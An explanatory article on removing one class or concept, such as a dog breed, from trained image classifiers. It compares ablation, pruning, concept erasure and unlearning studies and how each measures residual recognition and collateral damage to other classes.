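# Removing one concept from an image classifier and measuring the collateral damage

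## What removing a concept from an image classifier means

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's millions of internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels on a large set of pictures. Concept removal means trying to take one ability, such as recognizing a single dog breed, out of a trained network while leaving its other abilities unchanged. This is hard because the weights used to recognize the breed are also used to recognize many other classes.

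Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The most common version has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. An unusually large share of the classes are dog breeds. In 2012 the organisers of the ImageNet competition replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test how well classifiers make fine distinctions, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). *Deep Unlearning* (Kodge, Saha and Roy, 2023) counts 118 breeds, from the Chihuahua at class 151 to the Mexican hairless at class 268. One of the paper's tasks was to make an ImageNet classifier stop recognising class 200, the Tibetan terrier, but still recognise everything else, including the other 117 breeds. The Tibetan terrier, the Shih Tzu and the Lhasa Apso all have long coats that fall over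 their eyes, and one of the paper's classifiers confused the Tibetan terrier most often with the other two.

### From pixels to class scores

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers. In a convolutional network, the older of the two common designs, each layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights that slide across the grid. At every position, the network multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, the output map, with high values wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern. A filter and its output map together are called a channel, or unit. Each layer takes the previous layer's maps as input, so later filters can respond to combinations of earlier patterns. The patterns progress roughly from edges to textures such as fur, and then to parts such as muzzles. Vision transformers, the newer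 design, cut the picture into patches and mix information among them, but their final stage works the same way.

Just before its final layer, the network has reduced the picture to one list of numbers, the features. In ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, the list has 2,048 entries. The final layer, or head, turns the features into one score per class. In the notation of Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, slightly simplified, the score for class k is

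sₖ = wₖ · z + bₖ

where z is the feature vector, wₖ is a list of weights of the same length that belongs to class k, and bₖ is a single number, the bias. The dot means that the network multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer.

An engineer can therefore stop the classifier from ever predicting "Tibetan terrier" by setting that class's bias to minus one million, which leaves the other 999 scores unchanged. Kodge and colleagues mention this as a trivial baseline that can satisfy accuracy tests even though information about the class persists in the weights. The features do not change, so anyone can recover the breed by training a new head on them.

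### Classes and concepts

A class is a label that the head can output, while a concept is anything that the network represents, such as "long coat", "grass in the background" or "dog", whether or not it has a label. ImageNet has no "dog" class, because its organisers chose the 1,000 categories so that none contains another. Researchers who need one have to merge classes 151 to 268, as *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) does. But a network that distinguishes 118 dog breeds from one another and from everything else almost certainly still represents dogs.

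The removal of a class is easy to test at the level of outputs, because labelled test pictures exist and the classifier's head has a score for the class. The head has no score for a concept such as "long coat", so a tester has to collect pictures labelled for coat length and train a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the frozen features to see whether it can still predict coat length. The result holds only for the kind of classifier used in the test. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) note in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that methods which edit a network's representations may guarantee erasure only against a chosen family of predictors, such as linear ones.

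Damage also means something different in the two cases. Removing "Tibetan terrier" should ideally not affect how well the network recognises a Lhasa Apso, but removing "long coat" should make it worse at this if it relied on coat length. The tester must therefore decide beforehand which losses to count as part of the removal. A breed also has a natural point of comparison, a network retrained without that breed's photographs, while other concepts may not. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a general capability such as edge detection arises from many different training examples, so there may be no specific subset to leave out. "Long coat" falls somewhere in between, because one could drop every long-haired animal from the training set, but that would also remove many whole classes.

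### Three families of method

The most direct approach is ablation, which switches off parts of the network. A researcher looks for channels that respond to the target concept, or whose removal most reduces recognition of it, and sets each channel's output to zero or to its average. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, warns that pruning concept-related neurons tends to suppress a concept without eliminating it, so it may return later.

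Concept erasure estimates directions in the features that vary with the presence of the target concept, then subtracts them from every feature vector. A direction is a weighted combination of feature entries. The method aims to prevent a specified family of classifiers from predicting the concept from the features.

Class unlearning changes the weights, usually through further training. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) lists several methods, including continuing to train on only the remaining classes, training to raise the error on target images, and training on target images with random labels.

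These kinds of removal overlap. Kodge and colleagues look for target-specific directions in each layer and then change that layer's weights to remove them, which has the same effect as erasing the directions from the layer's input. *Train Once, Forget Precisely* (2025) describes an unlearning method, Forsaken, that resembles ablation because it learns a mask over neurons.

### Forget accuracy, retain accuracy and the retrained model

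Nearly every study reports forget accuracy, the share of target-class pictures that the edited model still labels correctly, and retain accuracy, the same share for pictures of the retained classes. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, compute each on both training pictures and unseen test pictures of the same classes. The distinction matters because a model could fail on the pictures used in the removal and still recognise new ones.

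ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so each picture of a Tibetan terrier accounts for two percentage points of forget accuracy. Retain accuracy averages over 999 classes, so large losses in a few of them barely change it. If accuracy on five similar breeds fell from 80% to zero, retain accuracy would drop by only 0.4 points. Researchers who want to measure damage to those breeds have to report them separately as neighbour classes, which are the retained classes most similar to the target. They identify these classes from the original model's confusions or from distances between features.

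Most researchers use a retrained model as the standard for a good removal, because accuracy alone does not settle what one should look like. The retrained model has the same network design and training procedure, but it is trained from scratch without any images of the target class. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines the goal of class unlearning as a model that behaves as if its training had included only the retained data. The retrained model's forget accuracy is zero because the target label never occurred in its training. It still assigns some label to every picture of a Tibetan terrier, presumably that of a similar breed in most cases, and a faithful removal would reproduce those labels.

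A stricter version of the definition allows for chance. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so retraining twice gives two slightly different models. The formal definition that Triantafillou and colleagues discuss therefore compares probabilities. For every set R of possible models, it requires

Pr[edited model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in R] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are close to zero, even someone who can inspect all the weights has almost no way to tell an edited model from a retrained one. Kodge and colleagues settle for a weaker demand, that the two models give approximately the same outputs on test images. Even that comparison can be out of reach. Retraining is expensive, which is the main reason for wanting a shortcut, and Kodge and colleagues had no retrained models for ImageNet because of the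 cost.

### Deleting influence and preventing recognition

"Removal" can mean two things. The first is deleting the influence of the target's training images, so that the edited model matches one retrained without them. The second is making the target unrecognisable, so that nobody can pick it out from the model's outputs or features. *ESC Erasing Space Concept for Knowledge Deletion* (Lee et al., 2025) calls this second, more demanding goal "knowledge deletion".

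"Unlearning" has several meanings in the literature. Suppose an owner asks a company to delete one photograph of her Tibetan terrier. A model retrained without that photograph would probably still label it correctly, because the model would learn the breed from the other photographs. Triantafillou and colleagues call the removal of specific examples "untraining", which would change almost nothing in this case. They use "unlearning" only for making a model match one trained without any examples of the breed. The two are the same when the request covers every image of the class, as it does in class unlearning. Both use a retrained model as the reference, so both concern the influence of training examples.

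Retraining can remove that influence and still leave the breed recognisable. If a network is trained only on the other 999 classes, no photograph labelled "Tibetan terrier" has shaped its weights. But to separate the Lhasa Apso from the Shih Tzu, and both from 115 other breeds, the network has to learn features that vary with coat, muzzle and build. Tibetan terriers have their own combination of these traits, so their photographs are likely to occupy a distinct region of the feature space. Someone with a modest number of labelled photographs can then train a linear probe to pick them out. Cai and colleagues recovered absent classes from retrained models this way. Gao and colleagues attribute the effect to the transferability of learned features, which is normally one of the main attractions of deep networks.

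The reverse can happen too. Cai and colleagues' method alters only the features that a service hands out, not the network's weights. If it works, recipients cannot recognise the target, but the influence of the target's images remains in the weights that the service keeps.

Which goal matters depends on who wants the concept removed. Privacy requests, such as those under the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law, mostly concern influence, because the person wants the model to be as it would have been without their data. That may not be enough in face recognition. Cai and colleagues describe a service that deletes a person on request but still releases face features, which a recipient with photographs of that person can use to train a new recogniser. An operator whose policy bans a category altogether also wants the ability to recognise it gone, and has little reason to care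 which training images that ability came from. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) similarly argues that deleting the influence of certain data from a generative model does not remove what the model can still produce by generalising from the rest.

Researchers who study how networks work have a third motive, which is to learn what a network uses a concept for by removing it and seeing what else changes. The concept needs to be unreadable at the point of the edit, because if later layers can still read it, unchanged behaviour does not show that the network had no use for it.

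Which tests are informative also depends on the goal. A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to infer whether a given picture was in its training set, so it is a reasonable test of influence. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that it is the wrong test when the aim is to remove a dangerous behaviour, because a model can pass it for the listed examples and keep its knowledge of everything similar. A linear probe may show that the Tibetan terrier is still recognisable in an edited model even if the training images' influence is gone, since the probe might do just as well on a model retrained without them.

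### Residual recognition and collateral damage

A removal can fail through residual recognition, where the target remains recognisable in the outputs or only in the features. It can also fail through collateral damage, where performance drops on something other than the target, including new tasks that other people use the features for. The abstract of *R-ESC*, a paper on a feature-editing method, lists both among the persistent problems of existing approaches.

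The measured damage depends on whether the edited model is compared with the original or with a model retrained without the deleted data. *Position* (2026), a paper about language models, points out that if retraining is the reference and the deleted data contributed to some other capability, a properly unlearned model has to lose that capability too. Pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, may have helped the network learn about long coats. The retrained model could then be slightly worse than the original at recognising a Lhasa Apso, and an edit that reproduced this loss would count as damaging when compared with the original but accurate when compared with the retrained model. The retrained model could also be slightly better at recognising a Lhasa Apso, because it has one fewer similar label to choose from.

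Reducing residual recognition can increase collateral damage because classes share features. *Train Once, Forget Precisely* describes learned representations as distributed and entangled, and a short calculation shows why that matters. Let u be a direction of length one that an edit erases, so that the features z become z − (u · z)u. Call the Lhasa Apso class 1 and the Shih Tzu class 2. On a photograph of a Lhasa Apso, the classifier prefers the right answer to the wrong one by the margin s₁ − s₂. The erasure changes this margin by

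−((w₁ − w₂) · u)(u · z)

The change is zero if the head does not use u to tell the two retained breeds apart, or if the photograph has no component along u. Neither is likely when u reflects a feature useful for all three breeds, such as the way long hair falls around the face. Erasing only one direction may do little harm, but a probe may still detect the Tibetan terrier from the directions that are left. Erasing more directions leaves less information for the probe but puts more of the neighbours' margins at risk. Cai and colleagues likewise object that projection methods in general either leave target information in the directions they keep or lose information about retained classes with the directions they drop.

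Editing the bias does no damage to the other classes' scores but leaves the features fully readable. Setting every feature to zero hides the Tibetan terrier completely but also erases the information about every other class. It is less clear how much of the trade-off between these extremes is unavoidable. Cai and colleagues try to get around it by moving the target's features onto those of retained classes, so that any new classifier would classify a Tibetan terrier as an ordinary example of another class. Gao and colleagues leave the trade-off between erasing feature-level information and keeping performance on the retained data to future work.

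## Experiments that switch off units and channels

The simplest way to look for a removable concept is to switch off one channel at a time and see which predictions change. If a network represented each dog breed in a few dedicated channels, this procedure would find them, and removing a breed would be easy. Two groups ran such experiments in 2018 and drew nearly opposite conclusions, largely because they measured damage differently.

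### Selective units and overall accuracy

An obvious place to look for a class is in the units that respond to it most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, scored every unit with a selectivity index adapted from neuroscience. They averaged the unit's output over the test pictures of each class, found the class with the highest average, and computed

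selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the average for that class and μ_rest is the average across all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. A unit that averages 4 on Tibetan terriers and 1 on everything else scores (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6.

The group then ablated units in three networks: a small one that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and ships), and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they compared the selectivity index with how much the network's test error rose after the unit was removed. If the networks relied mostly on selective units, the two would rise together. On the digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0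 means no relationship. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. The early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, too, selective channels mattered no more than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance, and that studying networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

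The index has a further weakness for anyone who wants to remove a concept. It compares the top class with the average of all the others, so in a network with 1,000 classes, a few other classes with similarly high activations barely change it. A unit that averages 4 on Tibetan terriers and 0.5 on each of the other 999 classes would have an index of 0.78. A unit that averages 4 on twenty long-coated breeds and 0.5 on everything else would have an index of 0.75, yet switching it off would probably harm the classification of all twenty breeds.

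### Damage to individual classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied that an average over all classes hides the damage. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scene photographs in 365 classes. They then removed one unit at a time and recorded the change in accuracy for each class as well as overall.

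One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. When it was removed, overall accuracy on Places fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 points on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

Removing a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the units in that layer. Some of this is probably chance, because each class had only 200 validation pictures and the worst of 365 results will look bad even if removing the unit has little effect. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by removing random combinations of the layer's units, called random directions, instead of single units. Removing single units did more damage to the worst-hit class. Selectivity also predicted the damage to the worst-hit class reasonably well,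 but it did not predict the overall damage, as Morcos and colleagues had found, so the two studies are compatible.

The reply suggests that a few units can account for much of a network's ability to recognise a class, which is encouraging for concept removal. The group repeatedly removed whichever unit's removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had a negligible effect. More worryingly, the units rarely served only one class. The bed unit served both youth hostels and bedrooms. In an ImageNet network, removing a unit that responded to signs on a white background harmed the classes ambulance, tow truck and pop bottle. Few people would think of a pop bottle as similar to an ambulance, so a tester who checked only the most similar classes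 could miss this kind of damage.

### What single-unit ablation cannot show

Two years later, *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) described two limits of ablation. First, it only shows the effect of removing a unit from a network that was trained with it. It cannot show whether the network needed such a unit to learn the task. Second, several units may carry the same information, so removing any one of them has little effect, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the information is unimportant.

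Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that penalised or rewarded the average selectivity of the units. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity about twentyfold while losing around 2 points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity made both networks less accurate. They also checked whether the penalty had merely moved selectivity from single units into weighted combinations of units, and found that it had reduced selectivity there too.

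A network can therefore classify well with almost no class-selective units. An engineer who searched such a network for a "Tibetan terrier channel" would find no channel worth removing, even though the network might recognise the breed well.

In ordinary networks, the importance of selective units seems to depend on depth. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) ablated growing numbers of channels in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, either starting with the most selective or in random order. Removing random channels reduced overall accuracy more in the early and middle parts of the network, while removing selective channels reduced it more in the last part. If ablation can remove a class cleanly, it is most likely to do so in the last few layers.

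### Removing twenty units for one scene

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested the effect of removing a class's most important units together. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another convolutional network, which they had trained on the 365 scene classes of Places. For each class, they ranked the units by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one alone. They ranked the units on training pictures and measured the final effect on validation pictures. Using separate pictures matters because units ranked and tested on the same pictures would look more important than they are. Accuracy was measured on telling the chosen class from all the others, where chance is 50%.

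The four most important units for the class "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy on the full 365-way task fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping only the top twenty units lowered accuracy on ski resorts only to 77.7%, but lowered accuracy on the full task to 2.1%. Results for the other classes were similar. On average, removing a class's top twenty units lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, and removing all the other units instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

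Although small, the 0.7-point drop in overall accuracy includes some collateral damage. Ski resorts make up one 365th of the validation pictures, so even a fall from 100% to zero on that class would lower overall accuracy by only 0.27 points. More than half of the drop must therefore have come from other scenes. These were most likely other snowy or mountainous places, because the units respond to snow and mountains rather than to ski resorts specifically. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best match a nameable concept tend to be important to many classes, so switching them off to remove that concept can damage other classes too.

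The network may still hold information about ski resorts after the twenty units are switched off, since the experiment shows that it uses those units but not that the other 492 are uninformative. Suppose that two channels each output 3 for a Tibetan terrier and 0 for any other dog, and that the breed's score is their sum. If the next-best class scores 4 on pictures of Tibetan terriers, the network classifies them correctly by 6 to 4. Switching off either channel lowers the breed's score to 3, and forget accuracy falls to zero. Yet the other channel still separates Tibetan terriers from other dogs perfectly, so a linear probe would detect them easily. Bau and colleagues left the later layers of VGG-16 unchanged, so their result shows only that those layers could not use whatever information remained. Conversely, a network may normally use a part even if switching it off has no effect, because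 other parts may compensate.

A fall in accuracy may not reflect lost information. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, stress that ablating a component is not the same as removing it. Setting a channel to zero gives the later layers inputs unlike those they received in training, and this alone could cause errors. The replacement value also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average output harmed their CIFAR-10 networks more than setting them to zero.

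### Pruning the channels most typical of a class

Pruning removes channels permanently, usually to make a network smaller and faster. *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses it to remove a class. The method is designed for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending their pictures to the central server. The devices can instead send the server measurements of how strongly each channel responds to each class.

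The method adapts TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a score that search software uses to find the words most typical of a document. A word scores highly if it is common in that document and rare in the others. Wang and colleagues treat each channel's output as a word and each class as a document. The procedure has five steps:

1. Each device runs its pictures through the network, sets negative outputs to zero and averages each channel's output map to a single number. It then averages these numbers over the pictures of each class. The server combines the results into a table, in which A(c, j) is the average response of channel j to class c.
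2. For the target class c, the server computes each channel's share of the layer's total response: TF(c, j) = A(c, j) / Σᵢ A(c, i).
3. It then computes how rare strong responses from that channel are: IDF(j) = log[(1 + N) / (1 + nⱼ)]. N is the number of classes, and nⱼ is the number of classes to which channel j responds at least as strongly as the layer's average channel does.
4. It multiplies TF by IDF and prunes the highest-scoring channels, between 5% and 15% of them depending on the network and dataset.
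5. The devices fine-tune the pruned network on pictures of the remaining classes.

In this example, a network with three classes has a layer with three channels, and the target class is the Tibetan terrier. The numbers are invented, and the logarithm is natural.

| | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to Tibetan terrier | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Response to Lhasa Apso | 6 | 1 | 2 |
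| Response to school bus | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| TF for Tibetan terrier | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Classes with a strong response (nⱼ) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| IDF | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| TF-IDF score | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Channel A responds most to the Tibetan terrier but also responds to the Lhasa Apso, so channel B scores highest and the server prunes it. The terrier's responses are now 5, 0 and 1, close to the Lhasa Apso's 6, 0 and 2. The network would probably classify the terrier as a Lhasa Apso, and a retrained model might do the same.

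The protection for shared channels weakens as the number of classes grows. In a network with 1,000 classes, a channel that responds strongly to just one class has an IDF of 6.2, while a channel shared by twenty long-coated breeds has an IDF of 3.9. The shared channel would get the higher score if it responded to the Tibetan terrier 1.7 times as strongly as the single-class channel did. Pruning it could then harm recognition of the other nineteen breeds. Wang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so their results do not cover this case.

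### What the fine-tuning step confounds

After pruning and fine-tuning, the networks closely matched retrained ones. A ResNet-20 without the last CIFAR-10 class scored 0% on that class and 86.4% on the other nine, against 86.3% for a retrained model. On CIFAR-100, the same design scored 57.2% on the remaining classes, against 57.1% for the retrained model. The procedure was roughly eight to ten times as fast as retraining. In the class-by-class comparisons on CIFAR-10, accuracy on each class stayed within 0.59 points of the retrained model's.

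Before fine-tuning, however, the pruned networks' accuracy on the nine remaining CIFAR-10 classes had fallen from about 84% to between 11.1% and 22.2%, depending on the network. Labeling every picture as the same one of those nine classes would score 11.1% on them and zero on the target. On CIFAR-100, the pruned networks scored between 1.0% and 5.4% on the remaining classes, where a constant answer would score 1.0%. A forget accuracy of zero in a network this badly damaged is not evidence that the pruning removed the right channels.

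Fine-tuning then restored the network using only pictures of the other classes. This is itself an unlearning method, so it could have kept forget accuracy at zero whichever channels the server had pruned. Wang and colleagues suggest that pruning the target's channels speeds up recovery because those channels no longer interfere with training. Testing this would require applying the same fine-tuning to an unpruned copy of the network and to a copy with random channels removed. Their two baselines, retraining from scratch and an unlearning method that adds noise to the weights, cannot separate the effect of pruning from that of fine-tuning.

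### Predicting the effect of removing many filters

Editing without fine-tuning avoids this problem but requires a more careful choice of channels. Because units overlap in what they do, the effect of removing many together is hard to predict from the effects of removing each one alone. Shah and colleagues developed COAR (component attribution via regression) to estimate the combined effect.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the method works with 22,720 convolutional filters. For a given picture, it switches off a random 5% of them and records the margin, meaning the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It repeats this 100,000 times with different random sets. It then fits a linear regression:

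predicted margin = b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the filters that are still on

The weight wᵢ is the estimated contribution of filter i to classifying this picture correctly. These contributions may not simply add up, because the layers of a network interact. Shah and colleagues therefore tested the predictions on new random sets of filters. The predicted and actual margins had an average correlation of 0.65. Estimates made by switching off one filter at a time reached only 0.34, which supports Leavitt and Morcos's warning about single-unit ablation.

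To remove a class, the group computed these weights for ten pictures of the target class and for fifty reference pictures drawn at random from ImageNet. They then gave each filter the score

τᵢ = (mᵢ − rᵢ) / √(sᵢ²/10 + qᵢ²/50)

where mᵢ and rᵢ are the filter's average weights on the target and reference pictures, and sᵢ² and qᵢ² are the variances of those weights. This is the statistic of an ordinary two-sample t-test. A high score means that the filter helps with the target much more consistently than with other pictures, so the edit switches off the filters with the highest scores.

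In the group's main example, switching off eight filters lowered accuracy on the class "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20%, or from 33 correct validation pictures to 10, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. The group also plotted the accuracy of every class before and after the edit, which is a better check for collateral damage than an average, and found no comparable loss elsewhere. The edit carried over to other kinds of picture. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes, accuracy on chain-link fences fell from 54.9% to 27.5% and overall accuracy stayed at 24.5%. Similar edits worked for the classes of folding chairs, military uniforms and revolvers.

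This is fairly good evidence that a small, targeted ablation can weaken a class without much collateral damage. Still, the network recognised one in five chain-link fences after the edit, while a retrained model would score zero. A dog breed would be a harder case than any of these four classes. Out of fifty random ImageNet pictures, about six would show dogs, and most likely none would show a Lhasa Apso or a Shih Tzu. The score would then do little to protect a filter that those breeds need. Adding pictures of neighbour classes to the reference set might help. Shah and colleagues say that ablation is probably not the most effective way to edit a model, and they used it mainly to test their estimates.

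### Pruning methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has tried to make pruning precise enough to need no repair. In *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning*, Gong, Yang and Tang (2025) prepare for removal requests during the original training. They penalise overlap between the filters of each layer, so that different filters respond to different patterns. When a request comes, they measure each filter's strongest response to each picture, average these responses separately over target pictures and other pictures, and select the filters with the largest difference between the two averages. They shrink the weights of these filters instead of deleting them. The filter ranked k-th out of n selected filters loses a fraction max(λ, 1 − k/n) of its weight. With their preferred λ of 0.4, the top filters lose almost all their weight and the lowest-ranked ones keep 60%.

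On CIFAR-10, this reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on the first class to 0% and its accuracy on the other nine from 94.1% to 90.3%, without fine-tuning. When the group repeated the test for each of the ten classes, accuracy on the removed class never exceeded 1%, and accuracy on the retained classes fell by between 1.6 and 6.9 points. These results are much stronger evidence for the choice of channels than Wang and colleagues had, because the network still worked immediately after pruning.

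Both parts of the method seem to matter. When Gong and colleagues pruned 5% of the filters in a network without the special training, it still recognised 43.3% of the target pictures. When they completely switched off the selected filters in the specially trained network, accuracy on the retained classes fell to 66.5%. The need for special training is a serious limitation, because most people who want to remove a class will have a network trained in the ordinary way.

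*PruneForget* (Tai, Zheng and Yeh, 2026) combines class removal with pruning for efficiency. The method scores each group of weights by how strongly it affects the network's output on the target pictures, relative to its effect on the error for retained pictures. A first round of training pushes high-scoring groups towards zero. The method then prunes half of the channels in every layer, favouring those groups for removal, and trains the network again to raise the error on the target and lower it on everything else. The table compares these results with the older ones for removing one CIFAR-10 class. Accuracy is for the nine retained classes, and forget accuracy after the last step was zero in every row.

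| Method and network | Before removal | After pruning only | After fine-tuning | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet-20 | 83.3% | 20.8% | 86.4% | 86.3% |
| Gong and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 92.5% | 92.3% |
| Tai and colleagues, ResNet-18 | – | – | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary pruning, in the same study | – | – | 94.7% | 94.3% |

The main improvement over 2021 is in the third column. After fine-tuning, all the methods come close to their retrained models, and the older method comes as close as any. Gong and colleagues also ran TF-IDF pruning on their own ResNet-18, and it kept 92.1% on the retained classes, more than their method kept without fine-tuning. TF-IDF pruning took 873 seconds, while their method took 0.13 seconds, not counting the special training. Neither newer study removed a class from a classifier trained on the full ImageNet, so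 neither shows what would happen to such a classifier's 118 dog breeds.

The last row of the table is a control that Wang and colleagues did not have. Tai and colleagues also pruned the original network in the ordinary way, without any unlearning objective, and it too misclassified every picture of the removed class. The most likely reason is that they fine-tuned it only on the retained classes, since a network still training on the removed class would be unlikely to misclassify every picture of it. The control came about as close to the retrained model as PruneForget did, with an average accuracy gap of 0.15 points against 0.14, and its predicted probabilities were slightly closer to the retrained model's. Choosing channels for their connection to the target therefore made almost no measurable difference.

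The methods gave different results when Tai and colleagues deleted a random half of the training pictures from across all ten classes. The retrained model got 7.6% of the deleted pictures wrong, PruneForget 7.4% and ordinary pruning 6.1%. The group regards removing a whole class as the easier task.

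## Why recognition survives when part of the network is removed

After Shah and colleagues switched off eight filters to remove the class "chain-link fence", the network still recognised one fence in five. Recognition can survive ablation for at least three reasons. The network may have duplicate detectors for the same cue, it may recognise the class from several different cues, or later layers may compensate for the loss of an earlier part. The ablation may also have been too weak or hit the wrong part, which many experiments cannot rule out.

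### Duplicates, alternative cues and later responses

Suppose two channels detect the hair over a Tibetan terrier's eyes. Each outputs 5, the breed's score is the sum of the two outputs, and the next-best class scores 4.

| Channels off | Tibetan terrier's score | Best rival's score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | Correct |
| A | 5 | 4 | Correct |
| B | 5 | 4 | Correct |
| A and B | 0 | 4 | Wrong |

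Switching off either channel alone doesn't lower accuracy, so each looks unimportant, a problem Leavitt and Morcos warned about. Removing both lowers accuracy on such pictures from 100% to zero. Either channel alone is enough to keep the correct class's score above the rival's, so recognition survives the loss of one without the network adapting.

Recognition can also survive because the network uses several different cues. Suppose that the coat adds 5 to the breed's score, the muzzle adds 3 and a show-ring background adds 2. Without the coat detector, the score is still 5, which is enough for the network to recognize the breed in a typical photograph. If the dog is also facing away, the muzzle adds nothing, the score falls to 2 and the network gets the breed wrong. Blurring the coat in the photograph helps to distinguish this case from duplicate detectors, because it would stop every coat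 detector from responding but leave the muzzle and the background intact.

For the third explanation, suppose a detector adds 8 to the breed's score, a later unit subtracts half of the detector's output, and other evidence adds 5. The score is 8 − 4 + 5 = 9. With the detector gone, the later unit has nothing to subtract, so the score is 5 and the answer is still correct. If the later unit had kept subtracting 4, the score would have been 1, so the unit seems to have repaired half of the damage.

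Some compensation comes from how transformers compute attention, the operation that mixes information among patches. Attention takes a weighted average of values from different positions, and the weights always add up to 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives an example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on the values 1, 1 and 0, which produce an output of 1. Blocking either of the first two positions before the network computes the weights shifts all the weight to the other, so the output is still 1. Blocking both shifts the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

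### Evidence for alternative cues

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest sets of concepts that support a classifier's answer. They represented each concept as a direction in the features, erased different combinations, and checked whether the answer changed. They tested three classifiers, including a ResNet-18 and a VGG-19.

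For some pictures of ships, the network's answer stayed the same when the group erased every concept on its list except "harbour". For some pictures of deer, keeping only "forest" was enough. Both concepts are backgrounds, so a network that lost everything it knew about a deer's body might still label some deer correctly. Other answers changed when the group erased a minimal set of two concepts, such as the presence of a bay and the absence of countryside. "Minimal" means that erasing either concept alone would not have changed the answer. This is fairly direct evidence of redundancy between cues, although the group notes that erasing one concept can also alter the strength of others.

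*Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) examines skin-disease classifiers that take clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale" as inputs. Leaving out any one concept made little difference, and the researchers could drop up to 18 without lowering the ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. They warn that this does not show which concepts are useless, because others may compensate for a missing one.

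### Removing blocks singly, in pairs and in groups

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tested joint ablation on a family of ImageNet classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Attention blocks mix information among patches directly, while Mamba blocks scan the patches in sequence and carry a running summary. The smallest model, MambaVision-T, has six blocks of each kind and labels 82.2% of the validation pictures correctly. To ablate a block, Kousar and Zia replaced its output with its average over 256 pictures. They measured accuracy on all 50,000 validation pictures.

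Removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 points, with an average of 0.34. To check whether these small losses reflected lost information, Kousar and Zia made a second change of exactly the same size at the same place, but shuffled its channels so that it no longer corresponded to what the block had computed. This did nearly the same damage. For the block whose removal hurt most, the shuffled change lowered accuracy by 1.29 points and the real ablation by 1.13. The results are close partly because removing the blocks did so little damage. In DeiT-Small, a transformer without Mamba blocks, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones, which shows that the test can detect lost information.

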